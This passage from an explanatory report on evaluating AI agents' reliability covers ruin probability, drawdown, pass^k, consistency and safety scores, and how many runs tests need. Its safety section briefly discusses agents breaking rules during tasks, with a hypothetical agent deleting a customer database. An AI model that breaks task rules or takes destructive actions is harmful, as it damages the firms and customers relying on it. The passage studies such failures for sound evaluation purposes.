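With agent B, a bad month costs the small firm 2,900. The firm's chance of ruin within a year is 20% with 2,000 in the bank, 10% with 3,000 and 3% with 5,000. It needs about 6,600 to bring that chance below 1%. The chance of ruin is the most directly useful measure here because the owner can use it to decide how much cash to hold.

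Ruin probability also depends on the order of events, since a firm that has had time to save can survive a bad month that would have closed it at the start. Agent C's bad months are less dangerous because each costs the firm only 557, so it takes four in a row to ruin the firm at the start.

Ruin probability doesn't distinguish between outcomes short of ruin, so a firm that ends the year with 5 in the bank counts as a success, just like one that ends with 5,000. It depends on the firm as well as the agent, so a developer can't publish one figure that suits every buyer. The figures above also assume that each month's results are independent of the others, which a series of one-month tests cannot confirm.

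### Maximum drawdown

Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low point within one run, usually as a share of the peak:

$$\mathrm{MDD} = \max_{s \le t}\frac{W_s - W_t}{W_s}.$$

Suppose two trading agents both start with 1,000 and finish with 1,200. The first agent's balance rises steadily. The second's rises to 2,000, falls to 700 and recovers to 1,200. Their profits are the same, but the first agent has a drawdown of zero and the second has a drawdown of 1,300, or 65%. This matters to a firm because an owner or lender who saw that fall might well have stopped the agent before it recovered.

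The peak used to measure drawdown can be the starting balance. The shop that a Claude model ran in Anthropic's office lost a little over 20% of its starting net worth, so its drawdown was at least that large. The drawdown was larger if the shop's net worth rose above its starting level before falling.

Drawdown can't detect an agent that stops working. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst Vending-Bench run, in which it sold nothing, has a drawdown of only about 5%.

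Comparisons also require runs of equal length, because a longer run has more time for a large fall. Agent B's chance of at least one bad month rises from 46% in one year to 71% in two. Each run has its own drawdown, so the tester must also summarise drawdowns across runs, and a median can again hide the bad months. B's median drawdown over a year is zero, because more than half of all years contain no bad month.

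### Repeated success: pass@k and pass^k

Many tests record only whether the agent succeeded. If it succeeds at a task with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, two measures describe $k$ attempts at that task:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k.$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.9$, then pass@8 is almost 100% and pass^8 is 43%. Pass@k suits work where someone can check the attempts and keep the best one, such as code that has to pass a set of tests. A purchasing agent's orders take effect whether they are good or bad, so pass^k is the relevant measure. To have a 95% chance of getting all 30 daily orders right, an agent needs a success rate of 99.83% per order.

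To estimate pass^k from $n$ runs with $c$ successes, a tester can calculate the share of all groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k} = \binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so the estimated chance that two runs both succeed ($k = 2$) is 60%. Squaring the observed success rate would give 64%, but that method gives estimates that are slightly too high on average.

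On a benchmark with many tasks, the tester has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average. Raising the average success rate to the power $k$ can give a very different answer. These three agents all have an average success rate of 90%:

| Success rate on each task | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | almost 100% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | almost 100% | 58% |
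| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% |

If failures are concentrated in a few tasks, the average of $p^k$ is higher and the gap between pass@k and pass^k is smaller. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the agent tests by Rabanser and colleagues, describes the gap as substantial for all the models tested. Many of the models' failures were therefore occasional ones, on tasks that the agent could also solve.

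An agent with a high pass^k isn't always more reliable on a firm's workload. If a firm draws eight tasks at random from a large pool, each of the three agents in the table has a 43% chance of completing all eight. The agent that always fails on the same tenth of tasks is better only if the firm repeats the same task, or finds out which tasks the agent fails on and gives them to someone else.

Pass^k also treats all failures alike, so ordering 41 cases instead of 40 counts the same as ordering 4,000. Like any pass-or-fail score, it depends on where the tester sets the pass mark.

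### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of consistency that doesn't depend on how often an agent succeeds. They start from the variance of pass-or-fail results, which is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ if a share $\hat p$ of the runs succeed. This variance is largest at a success rate of 50%, where it equals ¼. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the outcome consistency of a task:

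$$1 - 4\hat p(1-\hat p) = (2\hat p - 1)^2.$$

An agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs per task, the possible values are:

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains a mistake in the formula used in an earlier version of the paper. The formula divided the variance between runs by the variance possible at each task's own success rate, instead of by ¼, and it calculated these two variances in slightly different ways. For five runs, the ratio was always 1.25 unless all the runs agreed, so the score was negative and the software set it to zero. An agent that succeeded four times in five therefore received the same score as one that succeeded three times. Four readers independently reported the problem, and the final version of the paper uses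 the corrected measure.

An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score. Rabanser and colleagues intended this, because a firm can deal with predictable failure by giving the task to a person or finding and fixing the cause. A low score would also mix consistency with ability, which the success rate already measures. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their work. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and scores 1, while the other has a 60% chance of success on every task and scores 0.04.

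An agent can have high outcome consistency and still fail most of the time, so a buyer also needs to know its accuracy. The least accurate of the 15 agents on the Princeton University tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time, but its outcome consistency is 0.80, and only four agents are more consistent.

Outcome consistency is also not fully independent of accuracy. Because $(2p-1)^2$ curves upward, its average over tasks can't be lower than its value at the agent's average success rate. An agent with 16.7% accuracy therefore can't score below 0.44, while one with 50% accuracy can score zero. The agent with the lowest outcome consistency on the tracker, 0.55, has an accuracy of 50.3%.

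One way to remove this advantage is to compare the variance within tasks to the maximum that the agent's overall accuracy $\bar p$ allows:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } p_t(1-p_t)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)},$$

where $p_t$ is the success rate on task $t$. This adjusted score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it has the same chance on every task. Applied to the tracker's figures, it lowers the least accurate agent from 0.80 to about 0.64, and from fifth place to about twelfth. An agent with 79% accuracy drops only from 0.87 to about 0.80. This is a rough calculation, because the tracker's figures combine two benchmarks, but it suggests that the published measure flatters agents that rarely succeed.

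### Consistency of actions and resources

Two runs can reach the same result in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that fulfils orders and charges the customer's card sometimes before checking the stock and sometimes after. An interruption can then leave some customers charged for goods that the shop doesn't have.

They measure such differences with two scores. For the first, they calculate what share of each run's actions belongs to each type, and then compare the shares $P$ and $Q$ of every pair of runs with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

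$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The formula's result ranges from 0, when two runs have identical shares of each action type, to 1, when they have no action type in common. The score is 1 minus the average result over all pairs of runs. If one run is half stock checks and half emails, and another is only emails, the result is 0.31 and the score is 0.69. Princeton University's *Methodology* takes the square root of each result first, which would lower the score to 0.44, so readers need to check which version a table uses.

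The other score compares the order of actions. It is based on the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose one run checks the stock, charges the card, ships the goods and emails the customer, and a second run does the same but charges the card before checking the stock. Each action makes up the same share of both runs, so the score that compares shares is 1. Turning one four-action sequence into the other takes two replacements, so the sequence score is 0.5.

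Neither score measures the amounts involved. An order for 40 cases counts as the same type of action as an order for 400. In the Beer Game, where a player's only action is to place an order each week, both scores would be perfect in every run, even if one run cost five times as much as another. The scores are useful for auditing an agent's procedure, but they can't replace monetary measures.

Resource consistency covers what the agent itself uses, such as time, computing costs and the number of calls to other software. It takes the CV of each resource across runs, averages them and converts the average to a score between 0 and 1:

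$$C_{\mathrm{res}} = \exp(-\text{average CV}).$$

If the running cost has a CV of 40% and the duration has a CV of 20%, the average is 30% and the score is 0.74. This measure is helpful for budgeting but, like the CV, can miss rare extremes. It is also unclear which runs count, because the paper's appendix includes only successful runs while the Princeton University page includes all of them. The choice could affect the score, since failed runs may be unusually short or long.

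### What the consistency tests found

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on two benchmarks that give agents different amounts of freedom. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. They set the temperature to 0 wherever a model allowed it, so agents at normal settings may be less consistent than those tested.

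Reliability improved slightly over 24 months of releases, mainly on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were clearly more accurate than the models before them but no more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's limited set of actions makes consistent behaviour easier. A purchasing agent's work is closer to τ-bench if it orders from one supplier on a fixed form, and closer to GAIA if it has to find suppliers on the web.

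The agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order of those actions. On the tracker, scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their sequence. The agents' use of resources also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

Rabanser and colleagues suspect that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones because a larger model knows more ways to solve a task and so varies its approach more. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it is plausible and fits the finding that copies of Claude Code measured trading volume in different ways. The result also has limits in the tracker's figures, where the four most accurate agents have the four highest scores for outcome consistency. Below them, the pattern disappears, and agents with 44% to 53% accuracy are about as consistent as those with 62% to 71%.

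The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how the two are scaled. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80%, while the overall reliability score, which also includes tests of robustness and confidence, ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 and so has less room to rise. The lack of progress on GAIA is better evidence, because the comparison there is between new models and their immediate predecessors on the same scale.

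### Why safety is a separate score

Consistency scores don't measure how much harm a failure does. Rabanser and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o check the transcripts for broken rules and rate the severity of each violation. A low-severity violation has a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. If a task contains several violations, only the most severe counts.

From these ratings they calculate two scores. Compliance, $S_{\mathrm{comp}}$, is the share of tasks without a violation. The severity score, $S_{\mathrm{harm}}$, is 1 minus the average weight among the tasks that do have one. They combine as

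$$\text{Safety} = 1-(1-S_{\mathrm{comp}})(1-S_{\mathrm{harm}}).$$

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 4 of 100 tasks, with two low violations, one medium and one high. Compliance is 0.96, the average weight is 0.5 and safety is 0.98.

Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of overall reliability because averaging would hide rare but serious harm. An agent that deleted a customer database in 4% of its tasks would have a safety score of 0.96. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, that agent's overall score would be only 0.01 lower than if it had never broken a rule, and a slightly better consistency score would offset the drop.

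Even when reported separately, the safety score can hide severe violations, because it multiplies how often violations occur by how severe they are on average. One high-severity violation in 100 tasks gives a score of 0.99, as do four low-severity ones. On the tracker, 14 of the 15 agents have a safety score of at least 0.90, although their severity scores range from 0.39 to 0.88. The weights also treat a high-severity violation as only four times as bad as a low-severity one, whatever it costs. For wrong charges and refunds, a firm would do better to record the amounts and calculate their CVaR.

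### Combining average and variation in one score

Some evaluators want a single number that rewards a good average and penalises variation. Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues (2026), in *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents*, propose one for agents that analyse company data. In their test, an agent must identify which suppliers delivered poor-quality goods, using records from a simulated supply chain. Its score is the number of supplier-product pairs it correctly identifies, divided by the number of distinct pairs in its answer and the correct answer combined. They tested 15 configurations from eight model families under four conditions, with five runs each. A run that failed to produce an answer got one retry, which hides some failures a business would experience.

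Business utility combines the mean score with the CV:

$$\text{Business utility} = \text{mean score} \times e^{-2.25\,\mathrm{CV}^{0.88}}.$$

| CV | Share of the mean score that remains |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 85% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 20% | 58% |
| 50% | 29% |

The best configuration, GPT-5.4 with extra-high reasoning effort, had an average score of 0.875 and a business utility of 0.695. This reduction from score to utility corresponds to a coefficient of variation of only about 7.5%. The reduction was considerably larger for the next-best configurations, and Łabędzki and colleagues conclude that most configurations are too unreliable to work on their own, even when their average scores look acceptable.

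The formula is steep because its numbers come from prospect theory, a model of how people judge gains and losses. In that model, a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and 0.88 describes how sensitivity declines as amounts grow. Łabędzki and colleagues acknowledge borrowing these values to represent lost trust. The values may be reasonable, but the original research was about gambles with money, not how much managers dislike variation in an analyst's work.

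A more serious problem is that an agent's business utility can fall when its work improves. An agent that scores 0.5 in all five runs has a business utility of 0.5. If one of those runs becomes perfect, the mean rises to 0.6, but the CV rises to 33% and business utility drops to 0.25. Even with four perfect runs and one at 0.5, business utility is 0.49, still below the steady agent's 0.5. No firm would prefer the steady agent, since it does no better in any run. The formula penalises unexpectedly good results as much as bad ones. CVaR avoids this problem because improving a run can never make it worse.

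The reliability score in EconEvals has a similar purpose but doesn't combine anything. Fish and colleagues use it in their litmus tests, which measure how a model chooses between conflicting goals, such as a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Each test's main result shows which goal the model favours and by how much. The reliability score, reported beside it, shows how coherent the underlying choices are. A model that takes 100 dollars today over 110 next year should also take it over 108 next year, and if it doesn't, its apparent impatience may be noise.

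More recent models generally had higher reliability scores. In the test of patience, Fish and colleagues tried 36 versions of the prompt and found that the wording made little difference to the main result. Reporting preference and coherence separately lets a reader see that a model has a strong preference but weak coherence, while a combined score might show only a middling value.

Coherence is different from low run-to-run variance in profit, and neither guarantees good decisions. A model that always preferred one dollar today to 1,000 dollars next month would be coherent. Fish and colleagues therefore add a third figure, a competency score, to measure whether the model can pursue a single clear goal in the same kind of task.

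## How many runs an evaluation needs

Thirty runs per model are enough to show that Qwen-3 4B incurs lower costs than GPT-5 mini in the Beer Game, but not whether GPT-5 mini incurs lower costs than Llama 4 Maverick. They also provide little evidence of how often any of the three models incurs disastrous losses. The number of runs needed depends on the question, and questions about rare losses require by far the most.

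### The mean and the standard deviation

An average over $n$ runs differs by chance from the agent's true average, typically by about the standard error, $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation across runs. In about 95% of evaluations, the true average lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one. In the results of Long and colleagues, GPT-5 mini has a standard error of $1{,}772/\sqrt{30} = 324$, so the 95% interval for its mean cost is 3,927 ± 634.

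Qwen-3 4B, at 1,585 ± 145, is clearly cheaper. Llama 4 Maverick, at 4,026 ± 753, might be better or worse than GPT-5 mini. If the true gap between those two were 99, as it was in the 30 runs, a tester would need about 6,000 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting it. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs.

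With five runs of GPT-5 mini, the same formula would give ±1,553. That range is too narrow, because five runs give a poor estimate of $s$. Multiplying the standard error by 2.78 instead of 1.96 corrects for this and widens the range to about ±2,200.

If outcomes are close to a normal distribution, a standard deviation measured from $n$ runs has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2(n-1)}$, which is 13% at 30 runs and 35% at five. GPT-5 mini's true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,400 to 2,400, so the 30 runs are not enough to establish that it is steadier than Llama 4 Maverick, whose measured standard deviation is 2,103.

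These formulas fail for an agent like B, which costs 800 in 19 months out of 20 and 4,000 in the other. In 21% of evaluations with 30 runs, B has no bad month, so the tester reports a mean of 800 ± 0, although the true mean is 960. Across all 30-run evaluations, B's "95%" interval contains the true mean only about 78% of the time, and its measured standard deviation is typically wrong by about half.

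### Failures nobody has seen yet

If an agent fails in a share $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The failure rate at which this chance drops to 5% is the 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs, all without failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

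If an agent completes $n$ runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is approximately $3/n$ when $n$ is about 30 or more. For five runs, the exact bound is 45%, so a model that completes all five of its Vending-Bench runs could still collapse nearly half the time. After 30 one-month runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% a month. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 70% if the months are independent.

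The usual standard error doesn't help when every attempt succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that it is then zero, although a perfect record doesn't prove the agent will always succeed. One failure in 30 runs, instead of none, raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 9.5% to about 15%.

### The worst run and the worst 5%

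Another run can only leave the worst result unchanged or make it worse. Suppose one tester runs an agent five times and another runs the same agent 30 times. Any of the 35 runs is equally likely to be the worst, so the second tester has an 86% chance of reporting the worse result.

A fair comparison uses groups of equal size. The tester with 30 runs can take every possible group of five and average their worst results. With the costs sorted from lowest, $C_{(1)}$, to highest, $C_{(30)}$, this is

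$$\sum_{i=5}^{30} \frac{\binom{i-1}{4}}{\binom{30}{5}}\, C_{(i)}.$$

The most expensive run gets a weight of one sixth, because one group in six contains it. The calculation requires the cost of every run, which is a good reason to publish all the costs.

Later runs can also be worse than the worst one so far. After 30 runs, the next one has a 1 in 31 chance of being worse than all of them, and another 30 runs have an even chance of including a new worst result. Regular use of GPT-5 mini will probably soon produce a result above its current maximum of 8,644.

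A 95% CVaR estimated from 30 runs depends on only the worst one or two. For agent B, 30 runs would give a CVaR of 800 in 21% of evaluations, 2,933 in 34% and the correct value of 4,000 in the rest. Even if costs follow a normal distribution, the standard error of the 95% CVaR is about 2.5 times that of the mean, so estimating it as precisely as the mean takes about six times as many runs.

### Consistency scores from five runs

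An agent that succeeds at random half the time should have an outcome consistency of 0. With five runs it can't score 0, because five results can't split evenly between success and failure. Its score is 1 in one case out of 16, 0.36 in five cases and 0.04 in the other ten, so the average is 0.2.

The bias arises because Rabanser and colleagues use the variance within the sample, which is too small on average. With $K$ runs per task, the expected score is

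$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(2\hat p-1)^2\bigr] = (2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}.$$

An agent with a 90% success rate should score 0.64 for consistency but gets 0.71 on average. This bias makes erratic agents look more consistent than they are and narrows the gap between them and consistent agents. A reader can remove it from a published average $C$ by calculating $(KC-1)/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of runs. On the Princeton University tracker, this correction reduces the lowest score from 0.55 to 0.44, but a score of 0.87 only to 0.84.

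The correction doesn't change the order of agents with equal numbers of runs, but it matters when the numbers differ. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent five times in each of 432 configurations on four scientific tasks. They report outcome consistency for every configuration with at least three completed runs. If they used the same formula, a coin-flip agent would average 0.33 with three completed runs and 0.2 with five, so a configuration could look more consistent because fewer of its runs finished.

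### Several demand paths, several runs on each

All 30 Beer Game runs of each model used the same demand path. GPT-5 mini's ±634 therefore reflects only the randomness between runs, not how its cost would vary under other demand. A firm usually wants to know the average cost over all the demand it might face.

Let $\sigma_{\text{path}}$ be the standard deviation of the agent's average cost from one demand path to another, and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ the standard deviation between runs on the same path. With $P$ paths and $R$ runs on each, the squared standard error of the overall mean is

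$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{path}}^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{PR}.$$

More runs per path reduce only the $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ term. If a path happens to be expensive, it is expensive in all its runs, and only including more paths can offset it. The table shows what a total of 30 runs achieves when $\sigma_{\text{path}}$ is 1,000 and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 500.

| Paths | Runs on each path | Standard error of the mean |
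|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1,004 |
| 6 | 5 | 418 |
| 10 | 3 | 329 |
| 15 | 2 | 274 |
| 30 | 1 | 204 |

On a single path, going from five runs to 30 lowers the error only from 1,025 to 1,004, and even a million runs would not bring it below 1,000. A tester with only that path would not notice the problem, because the usual formula gives an error of $500/\sqrt{30} = 91$ for 30 runs, which makes the result look 11 times as precise as it is.

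One run on each of 30 paths gives the most precise mean, but separating the variation between paths from the variation between runs takes at least two runs on each path. The variance between runs on the same path, averaged over paths, estimates $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$. The variance of the path averages estimates $\sigma_{\text{path}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{run}}^2/R$, so subtracting the estimate of $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2/R$ gives an estimate of $\sigma_{\text{path}}^2$.

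If creating a path costs $c_{\text{path}}$ and a run costs $c_{\text{run}}$, the most precise use of a fixed budget is about

$$R^* = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}}{\sigma_{\text{path}}}\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{path}}}{c_{\text{run}}}}$$

runs per path. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, apply this rule to coding tests, where new problems are expensive. A computer can generate demand paths almost for free, so in a simulated shop the rule favors many paths with few runs each. With the standard deviations in the table, a third run per path pays off only if a path costs more than 24 times as much as a run.

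Benchmarks with many tasks have the same structure, with tasks in place of demand paths. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent making 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. The standard error was 0.073 when they kept the tasks separate and 0.025 when they treated all 400 attempts as independent. More attempts at the same 20 tasks reduced the second figure further but added no evidence about other tasks.

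*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to divide 400 attempts among tasks when the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs of the same task. Four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 attempts at each of 10 tasks. The paper also recommends a simpler formula for confidence intervals, which treats all attempts as independent. With the same variances, the true standard error would be almost twice what that formula gives for the 100 tasks and almost six times what it gives for the 10.

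The right error also depends on what the tester wants to know. If only the tasks in the test matter, the differences between them are not a source of error, and the $\sigma_{\text{path}}$ term drops out. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling all attempts made intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems, and about twice as wide for the problems in the test.

### How much of the variation comes from runs

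Variance-component analysis estimates how much each source contributes. Mustahsan and colleagues report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{run}}^2}.$$

Most of the agents attempted each question 64 times on two benchmarks. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining documents.

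The ICC also limits how much repeated runs can narrow the interval for new tasks. Compared with one run per task, unlimited runs can narrow it by at most $1-\sqrt{\mathrm{ICC}}$. On GAIA's easier levels, where GPT-5 with web search had an ICC of 0.75 to 0.77, the limit is 12–14%. On the hardest level, where GPT-4o had an ICC of 0.30, it is 45%. Zhou and colleagues found a median of 14% and a maximum of 23% for 14 models on programming problems, although those models wrote a single answer and did not work as agents.

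Mustahsan and colleagues' claim that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises is too strong, because the ICC depends on how much the tasks differ. An agent with a 99% success rate on every task has an ICC of zero, because its success rate doesn't differ between tasks. In their own results on the hardest GAIA level, GPT-5 had a higher ICC than GPT-4o, but its results varied more between runs. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 44.2% and an ICC of 0.63, against 6.6% and 0.30 for GPT-4o. Multiplying the total variance of the pass-or-fail results by $1-\mathrm{ICC}$ gives a run variance of about 0.09 for GPT-5 and 0.04 for GPT-4o.

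The number of runs needed to estimate these components is uncertain. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 runs per task for structured work and at least 32 for complex reasoning, while Zhou and colleagues find two or three sufficient. They used 99 problems, and models got the same result, pass or fail, in all five runs on about 80% of them. A tester with only 26 difficult questions, as on GAIA's hardest level, gets less information from each run and probably needs more runs.

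Wiedmann and colleagues measured how much an agent's scores varied between configurations, such as different models, time limits and instructions. Among runs in which the agent made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration. If that figure is accurate, this run-to-run variation still makes up about a fifth of the variance between five-run averages.

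Their design still showed that, of the five factors they varied, giving the agent more information about the task had the largest effect. This factor ranked first in at least 99% of their bootstrap samples. Each level of information appeared in 540 runs per task, spread over many models and time limits. A firm can use this approach to learn which settings matter without running every combination 30 times, but it will not learn the tail risk of any one combination.

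### Comparing agents on the same paths

Two agents should face the same demand paths, because a path that is expensive for one is usually expensive for the other. The difference between their costs removes that shared part. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' average costs across paths, and both have the same variances, the squared standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{2}{P}\left[(1-\rho)\,\sigma_{\text{path}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}\right].$$

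With the earlier figures, 30 shared paths, one run on each and $\rho = 0.9$, the standard error is 153. If each agent had its own 30 paths, the standard error would be 289, and each agent would need 107 paths to bring it down to 153.

Milletarì and Kundu tested a model on 98 retail tasks before and after extra training. Its success rate rose from 0.640 ± 0.041 to 0.679 ± 0.042 (± standard error). Treated as separate samples, the two results differ by 0.039 ± 0.059, which is no evidence of progress. The published standard error of the difference is only 0.008. Variation between runs alone would produce about that much error with 20 attempts per task, so the figure probably leaves out how much the gain varies between tasks. With an error that small, the results show that the model improved on these tasks, but new retail tasks could give a different result.

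For pass-or-fail results with one run per task, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the agents disagree. If agent X alone succeeds on 15 of 100 tasks and agent Y alone on 5, the test gives

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|15-5|-1)^2}{15+5} = 4.05,$$

just above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

Sharing a random seed doesn't remove run noise in the same way. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents. One agent's runs had typically diverged by the fifth token at its normal temperature, and by the 56th at temperature 0. Only more runs can reduce this part of the error.

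Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs a comparison needs. They tested agents on 500 programming tasks, ten times each, and found that the score from one pass over all the tasks typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the 5% level, each agent needs about

$$n = 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

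runs. That is 9 passes for a gap of two points and 36 for a gap of one. Many published improvements are about this size and rest on a single pass.

Costs in the Beer Game vary far more. The table applies the formula to agents with different CVs, without the gain from shared paths.

| CV of cost | Runs per agent to detect a 50% difference | 20% difference | 10% difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2 | 7 | 27 |
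| 26% | 5 | 27 | 107 |
| 45% | 13 | 80 | 318 |

The smallest numbers are optimistic, because a tester with two or five runs doesn't know the CV well enough to rely on it.

### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap gives an interval for measures that have no simple error formula, such as a median or a CVaR. For results from 15 demand paths, the computer draws 15 at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the measure. It does this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the recalculated values form the interval. To compare two agents, it draws the same paths for both each time and records the difference in the measure.

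The computer has to draw whole paths with all their runs. Drawing single runs from the combined list wrongly treats all runs as independent. Zhou and colleagues drew problems first and then runs within each problem, using the same problems for every model. On a leaderboard of 16 models, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models were too close to separate at the 95% level.

A bootstrap can't produce a result worse than those observed. If agent B has no bad month in 30 runs, every resample costs 800 and the interval has zero width. Resampling GPT-5 mini's 30 runs would never give a maximum above 8,644. The method also works poorly with very few paths, since three paths give only ten different combinations. It suits means and medians from a reasonable number of paths, but the chance of an unseen failure has to be estimated with the bound of roughly $3/n$.

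### Reaching rare failures with fewer runs

Most testers don't have the resources for the 300 runs without a failure needed to put a 1% upper bound on the failure rate. Methods that need fewer runs each replace some of them with an assumption.

A tester can start runs from situations that often precede a failure. In an invented example, the agent misreads a late delivery in 20 of 400 one-month runs (5%). The tester saves those 20 situations and continues each one 20 times, and 40 of the 400 continuations (10%) end in collapse. The estimated risk of collapse in a one-month run is therefore 5% of 10%, or 0.5%. If the continuations were independent, the relative error would be about 26%, and ordinary testing would need around 2,800 full runs to get the same precision.

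The continuations aren't fully independent, because 20 of them start from each of the 20 starting points. If some of those situations are much more dangerous than others, the error is larger. The method also assumes that collapses rarely start any other way. With language models, the saved situation has to include everything the agent has read and written. In Vending-Bench, the agents' own alarmed emails seem to have driven the collapse, so an agent placed in the same shop with an empty history might wait for the delivery.

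Multiplying failure probabilities is riskier when they belong to different agents. If a purchasing agent and an agent that checks its orders each fail in 5% of cases, both fail in 0.25% of cases only if their errors are independent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so the 0.25% estimate is too low for such agents.

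Pan and colleagues also recommend accelerated testing, which engineers use to make products fail sooner. For an AI system, this can mean misleading inputs, deliberate errors or a harsher environment. Such tests are good at revealing how an agent fails, but testers can't use them to estimate the failure rate in normal use unless they know how often the harsh conditions occur.

Importance sampling makes that conversion. Suppose demand surges in 1% of months, and the tester simulates a surge in 100 of 200 runs. Of those 100 runs, 30 collapse, and none of the 100 ordinary runs do. Surges were 50 times as common in the test as in reality, so each surge run counts for 0.02 of a run, and each ordinary run counts for 1.98. The estimated collapse rate is

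$$\frac{30 \times 0.02}{200} = 0.3\%.$$

Ordinary testing would need about 14,000 runs to estimate the surge-related risk equally well. But the total risk of collapse could be much higher than the estimate, because 99% of months are ordinary, and 100 ordinary runs without a collapse are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 3%. A single collapse in those 100 runs would raise the estimate of total risk from 0.3% to 1.3%. The method works only if the tester knows how often surges happen and has good reason to believe that they cause nearly all collapses.

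In principle, a tester could also make unlikely tokens more common and then correct for the change. The correction multiplies together one probability ratio per token, so over thousands of tokens a few runs end up with almost all the weight. The method is more practical for demand, delivery times and supplier behaviour, which the simulation controls.

Extreme-value extrapolation uses the most expensive runs to estimate losses beyond any yet seen. The tester picks a high threshold and fits a curve to the amounts by which costs exceed it. For an excess $y$, the standard curve is

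$$P(\text{excess} > y) = \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale and $\xi$ how slowly the tail thins out. Suppose 30 of 300 runs exceed the threshold and $\beta$ is 1,000. The cost that one run in 1,000 will exceed then depends heavily on $\xi$:

| Tail shape (ξ) | Cost above the threshold, exceeded once in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3,000 |
| 0 (limit of the formula) | 4,600 |
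| 0.3 | 9,900 |

Thirty exceedances determine $\xi$ only to within about ±0.36, so any of these rows could fit the same data. The method also assumes that the largest losses come from the same process as the moderately large ones. That may hold for swings in ordinary stock costs, but an agent that stops trading or orders 4,000 cases instead of 40 has failed in a different way. In the Beer Game, the twelfth student team's costs were more than 20 times those of any other team, which shows how far off an extrapolation could be.

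### What long runs cost

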